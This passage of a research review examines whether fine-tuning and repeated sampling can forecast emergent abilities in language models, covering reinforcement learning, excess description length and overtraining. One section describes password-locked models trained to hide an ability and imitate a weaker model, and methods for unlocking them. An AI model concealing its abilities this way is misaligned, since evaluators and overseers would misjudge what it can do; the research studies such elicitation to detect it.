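They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that the best one determines its success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mechanism succeeds at a rate of exp(−7 · *N*^(−0.1)) and another at exp(−8 · *N*^(−1)), where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Up to one billion parameters, the first is better, and the model's success rate rises from 0.015% at 0.1 billion to 0.09% at one billion. Extending that trend to four billion parameters gives 0.23%,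 but the second mechanism would succeed 13.5% of the time at that size.

A curve with two mechanisms fit the data better, but it also has more adjustable constants, and the researchers admit that their test was superficial. Whatever its cause, the error is dangerous because a forecast from small models would predict that the ability arrives later than it does.

### Facts a model can sometimes produce

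Rare successes may also show what a model will learn quickly in fine-tuning. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code numbers that biomedical databases assign to terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before fine-tuning, they asked for each code 50 times at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which means picking tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. They counted a fact as latent knowledge if at least one of the 50 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 800 terms and tested it after each of 20 passes through the data, always taking the most probable token.

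The model could recall 2.8% of the codes at the start and had learned 71.9% by the end. It needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn facts with latent knowledge and 11.4 to learn the others. This difference remained after adjusting for how often the terms and codes appear in the medical literature.

By the end of training, the model had learned 69.7% of the facts without latent knowledge, compared with 98.4% of those with it. Fine-tuning could therefore often teach the model a fact that it had failed to produce in 50 samples. The model may already have been able to produce some of these facts occasionally, since a fact it gets right 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of never appearing in 50 samples.

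Learning a fact from the training set is a form of memorisation, but forecasting emergence depends on success with new examples. In a second experiment, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 terms from another database and tested it on terms they had withheld. Of the 379 withheld terms the model initially got wrong, it got only 22 (5.8%) right at any point. Nearly all the gains were among the roughly 40 terms for which it had latent knowledge. Fine-tuning could hardly have taught the rest, because nobody can work out the code for one term from the codes for others.

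### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

Reinforcement learning gives a stronger reason to expect that sampling will predict later performance, because it learns from the model's own successes. For mathematics and code, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If every attempt in a group fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts contains a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the problems that most need new reasoning are the ones that provide no signal.

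Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether models trained with reinforcement learning can solve any problems that their base models, from before that training, can't. They compared them by pass@k on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, with *k* as high as 1,024. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and often overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

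In a controlled run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over the same period, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes the model concentrate on solutions it could already find and lose some others. Their lists of solved problems fit this conclusion. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved all but one of those.

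Guessing could explain some of the base model's success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found valid reasoning in at least one solution for five of the six AIME problems they could judge, and for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems. Guessing explains even less of the success on code, where results followed the same pattern. But their claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones is slightly too strong. After short training on the 2,000 problems, models trained with three of the six algorithms matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the 821 test problems, and the clear decline came only with longer training.

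Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in ProRL (2025). According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they argue that prolonged reinforcement learning can let a model solve some problems that the base model failed even after extensive sampling.

Some later results also show gains at high *k*. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to its checkpoints. After four billion tokens, the checkpoint solved about 2% of GSM8K problems with eight examples in the prompt, no better than always giving the most common answer. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18% and also raised pass@32. When the researchers first fine-tuned a checkpoint on worked solutions, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32,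 much as Yue and colleagues had found. But 32 attempts may be too few for the base model to catch up, and the researchers left out failed training runs for the earliest checkpoints.

The evidence for new abilities is stronger for agents. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) sorts question-answering tasks into three categories. With 64 attempts per problem, reinforcement learning made no difference in one category and a modest difference in another. In the third, the model trained with reinforcement learning succeeded on 81% of problems, more than the base model, which beat a fine-tuned version. These figures come from a single small training recipe. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the same advantage over the base model for several algorithms and models, and the advantage persisted as the number of attempts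 grew.

On mathematics and physics, the newest results mostly support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. The paper still allows that longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counted problems that the trained model solved and the base model got wrong in all eight tries, then subtracted the reverse cases. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 5% success rate fails all eight tries about two-thirds of the time. Where the base model often reached the length limit before answering, most of the change came from whether the model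 finished within that limit.

The dispute remains open, but much of it comes from the choice of tasks and starting models. Base models trained on a lot of mathematics can produce many correct solutions, which further training can make more likely. An agent has to get a long series of actions right, so its base model may almost never complete a whole task even if it can manage each step.

### How well sampling predicts the results of post-training

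Even if reinforcement learning mostly amplifies existing successes, the base model's success rate may not show which problems will improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared ways of predicting the gain on each problem for two base models. The best base-model signal had a correlation with the gains of 0.36 for one model and 0.17 for the other. A checkpoint that had already undergone a different kind of post-training did better, at 0.52 and 0.34. Some of this agreement was shared noise, because the researchers had used the same base-model samples to calculate both the predictors and the gains. With separate samples, the correlations fell to 0.28 and 0.16 for the base-model signal and to 0.37 and 0.28 for the checkpoint.

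Repeated sampling seems to work better for comparing whole models. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally also had a higher pass@k afterwards. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which pass@k at large *k* predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning better than scores after fine-tuning did. Yu and colleagues also used repeated attempts in their near-perfect ranking of ten software agents.

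None of this shows that sampling predicts the effects of more pretraining. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, a larger model's success rate on each problem had correlations of only 0.38 and 0.22 with the gains from post-training. The problems that post-training fixes are therefore partly different from those a larger model can solve, so a signal that predicts one set may not predict the other.

### Whether sampling and fine-tuning would flag the same tasks

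The two methods would probably agree on many tasks with free-form answers. A model that occasionally solves a problem already assigns some probability to a correct solution, and fine-tuning can raise that probability. On the withheld biomedical terms, fine-tuning brought out only a few facts, and the model could already produce most of them by chance.

Repeated sampling and fine-tuning would disagree in other cases. Fine-tuning can separate checkpoints that all score 25% on MMLU, while repeated sampling can't. Fine-tuning can also succeed when correct answers are too rare to sample, because it shows the model solutions it would almost never write. Sampling works on a task that has an automatic checker but no worked solutions to train on. It might also reveal an ability that fine-tuning obscures, as in the agent tasks where the fine-tuned model did worse than the base model over 64 attempts.

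No published study seems to have compared repeated sampling and fine-tuning as forecasts of emergence on the same checkpoints. Bansal and colleagues come closest, because they measured prompted pass@k and fine-tuned accuracy at the same points in one pretraining run. But they related the base model's results to its performance after reinforcement learning, and didn't test which early measurement best predicted the prompted accuracy of later checkpoints. Researchers could answer that question with little change to the design, by making one forecast from the early checkpoints' rare successes and another from their fine-tuned scores, then comparing both with the point at which prompted accuracy began to rise.

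## Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

Fine-tuning can raise a pre-emergence model above chance in two ways. It can bring out an ability the model already has but fails to use when prompted, which researchers call elicitation, or it can teach the model an ability it lacks.

Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it affects what we should expect from further pretraining. If fine-tuning reveals the ability, further pretraining only has to make it accessible to a prompt. If fine-tuning teaches the ability, success shows only that a model of that strength can learn the task from examples chosen for the purpose. A stronger model will do the task when prompted only if ordinary pretraining text teaches it too. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's database codes are a clear case of teaching, and a later model will reproduce them only if they appear often enough in its training text.

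You can't tell from the training method whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either. Good demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would never have produced otherwise, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify existing behaviour, as Yue and colleagues believe it usually does. The most direct way to study the difference is to build models in which researchers know whether the ability was there before fine-tuning.

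### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. For code and mathematics, they locked DeepSeek models with 7 billion parameters, using the answers of a one-billion-parameter model as the weak ones. For MMLU, they locked Mistral-7B and put a correctly solved question in every training prompt, so the model learned to answer badly despite a worked example. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without the password, and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

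On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. The smallest MMLU subset in the OpenLLaMA study has about 880 questions, which is therefore not enough by itself to suggest that fine-tuning taught the ability. However, the few-hundred figure comes from Mistral-7B, a much stronger model than the OpenLLaMA checkpoints.

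Two further results suggest that the examples unlocked an ability the model already had. Fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one part of a task, such as one area of mathematics, usually restored performance on the other parts as well. And when the demonstrations came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that often made mistakes, the unlocked model did worse than with good demonstrations but still better than the Llama model, so the additional skill can't have come from the demonstrations.

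When a model learns a task from a few examples, a forecaster needs to be able to infer that it already had the ability. These experiments don't support that inference. Every locked model had the ability, so the experiments can't show how many examples a model without it would have needed. If the task is easy, such a model might need just as few.

The answer also depends on what it means for a model to possess an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits an ability if it answers well on a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can ask for a professional translation, for example, but can't include a dictionary. This definition excludes abilities that only fine-tuning can bring out. Under it, an early OpenLLaMA checkpoint possesses the MMLU ability only if a suitable prompt exists. Nobody has found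 one, but that doesn't prove that there is none.

The artificial locks may also be easier to open than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues used them because researchers know of only a few natural cases in which a model fails to show an ability it has. They point out that their models had practised the strong behaviour intensively, which may make it unusually easy to bring back, and that the lock may be a simple switch inside the network. To test part of this worry, they trained small transformers (18 million parameters) to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. They locked some by fine-tuning and trained others in the locked state from the beginning. Those locked from the beginning needed two to four times as many examples to unlock to the same extent, but the number was still small. The main results are therefore less likely to depend on locking a finished model. However,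 a model locked from the beginning has still been trained on thousands of correct answers with the password attached, whereas a pre-emergence model may never have produced a correct answer for the right reasons.

### Concepts that internal changes can reach before prompts can

The forecast relies on an ability staying hidden for a while during ordinary training and then becoming accessible. Password locks don't show whether this happens. The closest laboratory case comes from image generation. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models to draw 32-by-32-pixel images of coloured circles from a description of their colour and size. The models saw large red, large blue and small red circles in training, and were then tested on drawing a small blue circle, which requires treating colour and size as separate properties.

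Early in training, the models drew something close to one of the familiar combinations. To look for a hidden ability, the researchers tried two unusual ways of bringing it out. One added or subtracted the component for a concept, such as blue, inside the network. The other exaggerated the colour in the description, for example asking for a stronger blue than any in the training data. Both methods began to produce small blue circles after about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. Ordinary descriptions worked only after about 8,000 steps, and in some runs they never worked.

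Between those points, the models seem to have learned how to read the description. When the researchers took the part of the finished network that processes the description and put it into earlier checkpoints, those checkpoints could draw small blue circles from about the same training step at which the unusual methods began to work. The rest of the network already had the ability and lacked only a usable connection to the input. If large language models develop in the same way, further pretraining could supply that connection, and fine-tuning could supply it sooner.

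But further training doesn't always make an ability respond to ordinary descriptions. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and tested whether a model could draw a woman wearing a hat without having seen that combination. Changing the model's internals produced the combination after roughly 500,000 training steps, but ordinary descriptions still failed to produce it after two million. This counts as a false alarm in the four-way table at the start, because the model had the ability but didn't show it in response to ordinary descriptions even with four times the training. Evidence that an ability can be elicited therefore makes its later emergence more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

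The delay also depends on the training data. In another experiment, the researchers removed the colour word from half of the descriptions of red triangles and asked for a blue triangle. Exaggerated descriptions worked after about 1,000 steps, but ordinary ones still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. Park and colleagues conclude that when a concept forms is well controlled, but when a prompt can reach it "can be delayed arbitrarily". If so, we can't work out when an ability will emerge from when it forms, unless the delay is predictable too. The emergence law extrapolates from large training sets to small ones, so it doesn't assume a fixed delay, but it does assume that the same corpus will keep closing the gap at the same rate.

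These models are very different from language models. They handle only two or three properties with two values each, and the researchers assume that each concept corresponds to a direction inside the network. They also changed the network's inputs and internal activity rather than fine-tuning it, so the study doesn't show that a few hundred training examples would have revealed the ability at step 6,000. Different methods can give different results. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained new language models with password-protected abilities and compared ways of bringing them out. According to its summary, fine-tuning worked best and few-shot prompting worked moderately well, but changing the models' internal activity was not effective. Failing to bring out an ability by changing internal activity is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it.

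### Progress that accuracy doesn't show

A third possibility, besides elicitation and teaching, is that an ability is partly built. No prompt or internal change could bring it out yet, but the model is much closer to having it than it was at the start.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied this with a puzzle called sparse parity. The input is a string of *n* values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of *k* of them. The network must find which *k* matter. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. The puzzle is useful because partial knowledge doesn't improve accuracy. A learner that has found two of the three relevant positions still scores 50%, because the third value is equally likely to keep or flip the sign of the product.

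On almost all the kinds of network Barak and colleagues tried, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly to 100%. None of a million runs succeeded early, as some would have if training searched at random until it happened on the right triple. Barak and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified network, reaching 51% accuracy takes nearly as long as reaching perfect accuracy when the string is long.

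Training was making steady progress even while accuracy stayed flat. At the start, the updates are slightly larger for weights on the relevant positions than for the others, and training gradually amplifies this difference. The researchers could track this by measuring the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure rose gradually while accuracy and loss showed no improvement, and it distinguished networks learning a parity from networks trained on random answers.

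Here, too, an adaptation test would distinguish weaker from stronger checkpoints that score the same. Suppose a run needs 10,000 steps to solve the puzzle. A checkpoint saved after 6,000 steps needs another 4,000, and one saved after 9,000 needs only 1,000. Later checkpoints need fewer examples to rise above chance, much as they do for OpenLLaMA, even though no checkpoint before the jump has a complete ability for fine-tuning to reveal. The test would still correctly predict emergence, because the rest of the training run contains the same kind of examples as the fine-tuning set.

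The point of emergence can therefore shift in an orderly way even when fine-tuning completes an ability rather than merely uncovering it. The forecast depends on whether pretraining is also building that ability. In the parity experiment, the researchers guaranteed this by using one task throughout. A pretraining corpus contains a vast number of tasks in unknown proportions, and Barak and colleagues leave open how far their findings extend to real problems and whether language tasks contain parity-like searches.

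The two laboratory studies also disagree about what happens before the jump. Barak and colleagues found gradual internal progress, while Park and colleagues found that the internal ability also appeared suddenly, at about the same step whichever method they used to detect it. If an ability builds gradually, adaptation could give an early warning that grows stronger. If it forms suddenly, adaptation would give no warning before that point, and the only usable notice would be the time between when the ability forms and when it appears under prompting.

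### Training a handful of parameters

Nobody knows beforehand which abilities a real language model has, so researchers have looked for signs in the fine-tuning process. One sign is how much the model has to change. The reasoning is that bringing out an existing ability takes less information than teaching a new one.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained only a few randomly chosen parameters and left the others fixed. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training several thousand to several tens of thousands recovered 95%. Across model sizes and families, recovery followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of trained parameters grew.

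If each trained parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them can store at most 1,600 bits. Just the answers to MMLU's roughly 14,000 four-option test questions would take about 28,000 bits, so 100 parameters could store only about 6% of them. Most of what a model gains from such a small update must therefore already be in its other weights.

But some new rules are very short, such as the earlier invented example that a word belongs to a class if its third letter is a vowel. If a model can already identify letters and vowels, a small update might be enough to teach it to combine these abilities. The parameter count limits how much fine-tuning has added, but a small addition can still produce behaviour that no prompt would have brought out. The paper claims only a potential way to separate elicitation from teaching.

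### Excess description length

A more precise approach is to measure how much information fine-tuning transfers from the examples to the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines excess description length (EDL) to measure this.

The definition starts from the number of bits needed to encode a correct answer with the model's help, which is −log₂ *p* if the model gives that answer a probability of *p*. A correct answer with a probability of 25% takes two bits, and one with a probability of 71% takes about half a bit. The full definition can be explained with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, and both of them train their copies on it. She then sends the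 second answer using the updated model, and they continue this way through the list. At the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice. Answers to which the model already gives a high probability take few bits to send, so the length of the whole message depends on how quickly the model learned.

Part of that message is of no lasting use, because even the trained model can't predict new answers perfectly. Subtracting this part gives

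EDL = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) − *n* · *L*

Here *cᵢ* is the number of bits needed to encode the *i*-th training answer just before the model trains on it, and *L* is the average number needed to encode a new test answer under the final model. EDL is the part of the message that improved the model on questions it hasn't seen. If the training answers are random, the model may memorise them, but *cᵢ* and *L* are both about two bits for four-option questions, so EDL is near zero.

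In an invented example, two models take the same four-option exam, and both start by guessing. The first already has the ability and almost immediately works out what the exam requires. Its loss is 2.0 bits on the first answer, 0.6 on the second and 0.5 on each later one. The second model has to learn the subject. Its loss on the first eight answers is 2.0, 2.0, 1.9, 1.7, 1.4, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.6 bits, and 0.5 on each later one. At each stage, the loss on a new test answer would be the same.

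With four examples, encoding the second model's answers takes 7.6 bits in total. After those four examples, encoding a new answer takes 1.4 bits, so encoding four would take 5.6. EDL is the difference, 2.0 bits, or 0.5 bits per example. The table shows the same calculation for other training-set sizes.

| Training examples | Ability revealed: total EDL | Per example | Ability taught: total EDL | Per example |
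|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 bits | 1.40 | 0.0 bits | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.6 bits | 0.80 | 0.2 bits | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.6 bits | 0.40 | 2.0 bits | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.6 bits | 0.20 | 7.5 bits | 0.94 |
| 16 | 1.6 bits | 0.10 | 7.5 bits | 0.47 |

The models begin and end with the same performance, so comparing their scores before and after fine-tuning would not separate them, but EDL does. In elicitation, total EDL is small for the size of the improvement, and EDL per example falls from the beginning. In teaching, total EDL is large, and EDL per example can rise before it falls, because the early examples make sense only once the model has seen enough of the others. A researcher who tested only 8 and 16 examples would see EDL per example halve in both columns and might conclude that both are elicitation.

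Donoway and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the most informative test, they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication in one form, then measured EDL on a related task. The earlier training changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation and reduced the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which appears to be the full account of these experiments, reports the same distinction on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It also reports that controlled experiments causally link the patterns to what the model already knows.

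That is good evidence that prior knowledge produces the elicitation pattern. It is weaker evidence that the pattern always comes from prior knowledge, because EDL measures how quickly a model learns. Donoway and colleagues illustrate elicitation with a learner that is choosing between a few candidate rules and can settle on the right one after a single example. One could also say that the learner has acquired a new habit that was easy to learn. Both descriptions fit the fine-tuned model, but they may imply different results from further training, since a rule can be easy to learn from examples even if applying it would not help the model predict pretraining text.

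EDL also has practical weaknesses. It depends on the training procedure, so a learning rate that is too low would make a hidden ability look harder to bring out than it is. Learning the answer format can also make teaching look like elicitation, because a model picks up the format quickly and the value per example may fall at first, before the harder learning begins. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer, not the words around it.

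### What rank-1 fine-tuning shows about the OpenLLaMA result

The password-locked models, the image models and the parity networks could be checked independently of fine-tuning because their designers knew what to look for. They held the password, knew which direction inside the network stood for blue, or had chosen the relevant positions themselves. No such check exists for an OpenLLaMA checkpoint that scores 25% on MMLU. The only evidence that it has an ability comes from fine-tuning, which may have created that ability.

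Snell and colleagues present their experiments with restricted weight changes as a clue to the mechanism. Rank-1 LoRA moved the MMLU threshold about as far as full fine-tuning did. This favours elicitation, because with so simple a change, most of the ability must come from the original weights.

The content of MMLU also suggests elicitation. One exam question rarely gives away the answer to another, so a model that improves on new questions must have learned most of the facts in pretraining. Fine-tuning may instead give it practice with the multiple-choice format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results suggest. GSM8K's worked solutions, by contrast, demonstrate methods that apply to new problems, and a model could learn some of those methods from them. Snell and colleagues ran the LoRA comparison only on MMLU, where elicitation was already the more likely explanation.

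Even on MMLU, a rank-1 update is large enough that fine-tuning could be teaching the model an ability rather than revealing one. If LoRA is applied to four 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers, a rank-1 update trains about a million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If that held for LoRA, the update could store about two million bits, roughly 75 times the information in the answers to all the MMLU training questions. The estimate comes from whole models and may not apply to LoRA, but even a much lower capacity would be enough to store those answers.

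Donoway and colleagues' own thresholds lead to the same conclusion. They find that when fine-tuning teaches a task, LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning only if the model has to absorb more than about one bit per trained parameter. The MMLU answers contain 28,000 bits, which is less than 0.03 bits for each of the million trained parameters. Rank-1 LoRA should therefore have kept up with full fine-tuning whether the examples taught the task or revealed an ability the model already had.

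The smooth movement of the threshold also casts doubt on pure elicitation. Weaker checkpoints needed more examples. If every checkpoint already had the complete ability and only had to learn what the exam required, they should all have needed about the same number. The weaker checkpoints' abilities may have been harder to reach, or they may have been less complete, as in the parity networks.

Researchers could run sharper tests on the same checkpoints. They could train 100 parameters instead of a million to see whether the threshold still moves, and record the loss on each answer during fine-tuning to see how EDL per example changes with training set size. If weak checkpoints showed the teaching pattern and those near the threshold showed the elicitation pattern, it would mean that pretraining supplies what the weak checkpoints had to learn from examples. That would be the most direct support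 this kind of evidence could give the forecast.

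## Fine-tuning checkpoints along a training run

The emergence law works only if fine-tuned scores keep rising as pretraining loss falls. If a later checkpoint learned less from the same examples than an earlier one, its score would be misleading about how far off the ability is. Snell and colleagues found that scores rose regularly in OpenLLaMA, but they had at most nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model per task. Other researchers have fine-tuned checkpoints from longer runs, or compared many models trained in different ways, usually to find out which kind of pretraining is worth doing.

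### Progress that appears only after fine-tuning

Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, studied checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model trained on about three trillion tokens. They fine-tuned each checkpoint separately on four tasks, with 6,000 examples per task, and on a general set of instructions. They also tested each checkpoint with four worked examples in the prompt. On some datasets, the prompted score rose early in pretraining and then levelled off, and fine-tuning added little. On three other datasets, the prompted score did not change during pretraining.

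One of those three is MNLI, in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The final checkpoint got 32.7% right with prompting, about the same as guessing among three options, and 79.2% after fine-tuning. Later checkpoints scored the same as earlier ones with prompting but higher after fine-tuning. Pretraining had therefore improved the model in a way that prompting did not reveal, as it had in OpenLLaMA before the point of emergence.

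The table gives the average gain from fine-tuning at each checkpoint, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

| Pretraining step | Tasks learned in pretraining | Tasks not learned in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| 18,000 | 0.048 | 0.149 |
| 342,000 | 0.004 | 0.286 |
| 424,000 | 0.010 | 0.297 |
| 505,000 | 0.030 | 0.304 |
| 592,000 | 0.027 | 0.297 |
| 738,000 | 0.021 | 0.264 |
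| Final | −0.005 | 0.290 |

In the first half of the run, these averages show later checkpoints gaining more from fine-tuning than earlier ones, although Sun and Dredze write the opposite. Prompted scores on the unlearned tasks stayed flat, so the gain tracks the fine-tuned score, which rose steeply until somewhere around step 400,000 and then stopped rising. Prompted scores on the other datasets levelled off at about the same time, so the model may simply have been improving more slowly at everything. It is hard to say more about the second half because Sun and Dredze did not repeat their training runs and the last few values fluctuate by several hundredths.

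MNLI also looks like the kind of false alarm that Snell and colleagues' choice of tasks excluded. Fine-tuning improved the score at every checkpoint, yet the prompted score was still at chance after 738,000 steps, about 41 times the training the second checkpoint had received. A forecaster who expected every adaptable task to emerge within four times the compute would have been wrong. The emergence law might have done better, since it could have placed the threshold at a loss that OLMo-1B never reached, but nobody has fitted it to these checkpoints. A larger model may pass the threshold.

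A more demanding task shows a clearer benefit from long pretraining. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), three checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, pretrained on about 2, 21 and 210 billion tokens, were fine-tuned on a series of increasingly long reasoning problems, with the same compute limit for each. The last checkpoint reached stage 57, while both earlier ones stopped at stage 27. It also completed stage 24 with about one-ninth of the compute the first one needed. Adaptability rose with pretraining here, but the gain in final stage came entirely from the second tenfold increase in text.

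### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that the relation can reverse. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B and two 7-billion-parameter models on instruction data, and on data for training a language model to answer questions about images. For each checkpoint, they tuned the learning rate and kept the model that did best on the fine-tuning task.

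Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving on every benchmark as pretraining continued. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations, the checkpoint trained on three trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it performed roughly as well after fine-tuning as a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

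The effect also varied by task and model. In the image experiment, the score on the trained task kept improving with more pretraining, but performance on some unrelated tests fell. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline with up to three trillion tokens of pretraining.

OLMo-1B began to decline after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per parameter. The last 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA checkpoint had seen about 330 tokens per parameter, so overtraining probably did not affect the emergence-law experiment. But it could affect forecasts from small models that developers train for a very long time to limit the compute needed to run them.

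#### Growing sensitivity to changes in the weights

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained longer. At first the benefit of further pretraining outweighed the added damage, so the noisy models improved too. Past a certain number of tokens, the damage grew faster than the benefit, and the noisy models got worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

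They also proved a version of this for a simple two-layer linear network, which learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength *σ* lowers the loss by *σ*², but noise in the weights can then distort the feature, which adds at least 2*dγ*²*σ* to the loss, where *d* is the width of the network and *γ* is the size of the noise. If 2*dγ*² is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds about 1 through noise, so learning it is worthwhile. A feature of strength 0.4 lowers the loss by 0.16 but adds at least 0.20 through noise, so learning it makes the noisy network worse, even though it would improve the network without noise.

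In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute the problem more to the learning rate than to the amount of text. Developers usually lower the rate during pretraining, and theory suggests that this lets a model settle where small changes to its weights have larger effects, a property called sharpness. In simple networks, the maximum sharpness is about 2 divided by the learning rate, so cutting the rate to a tenth raises the maximum tenfold.

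SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model, was trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, and its developers lowered the rate only near the end. Its sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase. When the rate began to fall, both its sharpness and the amount it forgot in fine-tuning jumped. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Token count probably matters too, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models and still found that those trained on more text were more sensitive. But their longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so the effects of token count and learning rate are hard to separate.

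#### Why a failed adaptation can mislead

On ARC, the later OLMo-1B checkpoint scored higher than the earlier one before fine-tuning but lower afterwards. The later checkpoint had the ability before fine-tuning damaged it, so its lower fine-tuned score can't be due to a missing ability. Researchers therefore can't safely conclude from failed fine-tuning that a model won't gain an ability soon, unless they can rule out this kind of damage.

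A forecaster, though, cares about performance on the fine-tuning task, and ARC was not that task. There is less evidence that overtraining harms performance on the fine-tuning task. Besides the AlpacaEval result, Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for their small models on six tasks and found that very long pretraining eventually worsened the result on two of them, a test of textual inference and one of question classification. On GSM8K, the models forgot more of their pretraining but didn't get worse at the task. Rofin and colleagues did not examine test scores on the fine-tuning task. No one has yet shown that overtraining can reduce a fine-tuned model's score to chance, which would be necessary to hide an ability completely.

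In Rofin and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned at a lower learning rate kept more of their general ability than models that reached the same training loss at a higher rate. A forecaster should search for the best learning rate at each checkpoint separately, because a rate chosen for an early checkpoint may be too high for a late one and make the late one look less adaptable than it is.

### Lower loss, worse fine-tuned results

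Overtraining weakens the link between loss and adaptability within one training run. The link is weaker still between models trained differently. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training. Some models trained with more weight decay did worse after pretraining but better after fine-tuning.

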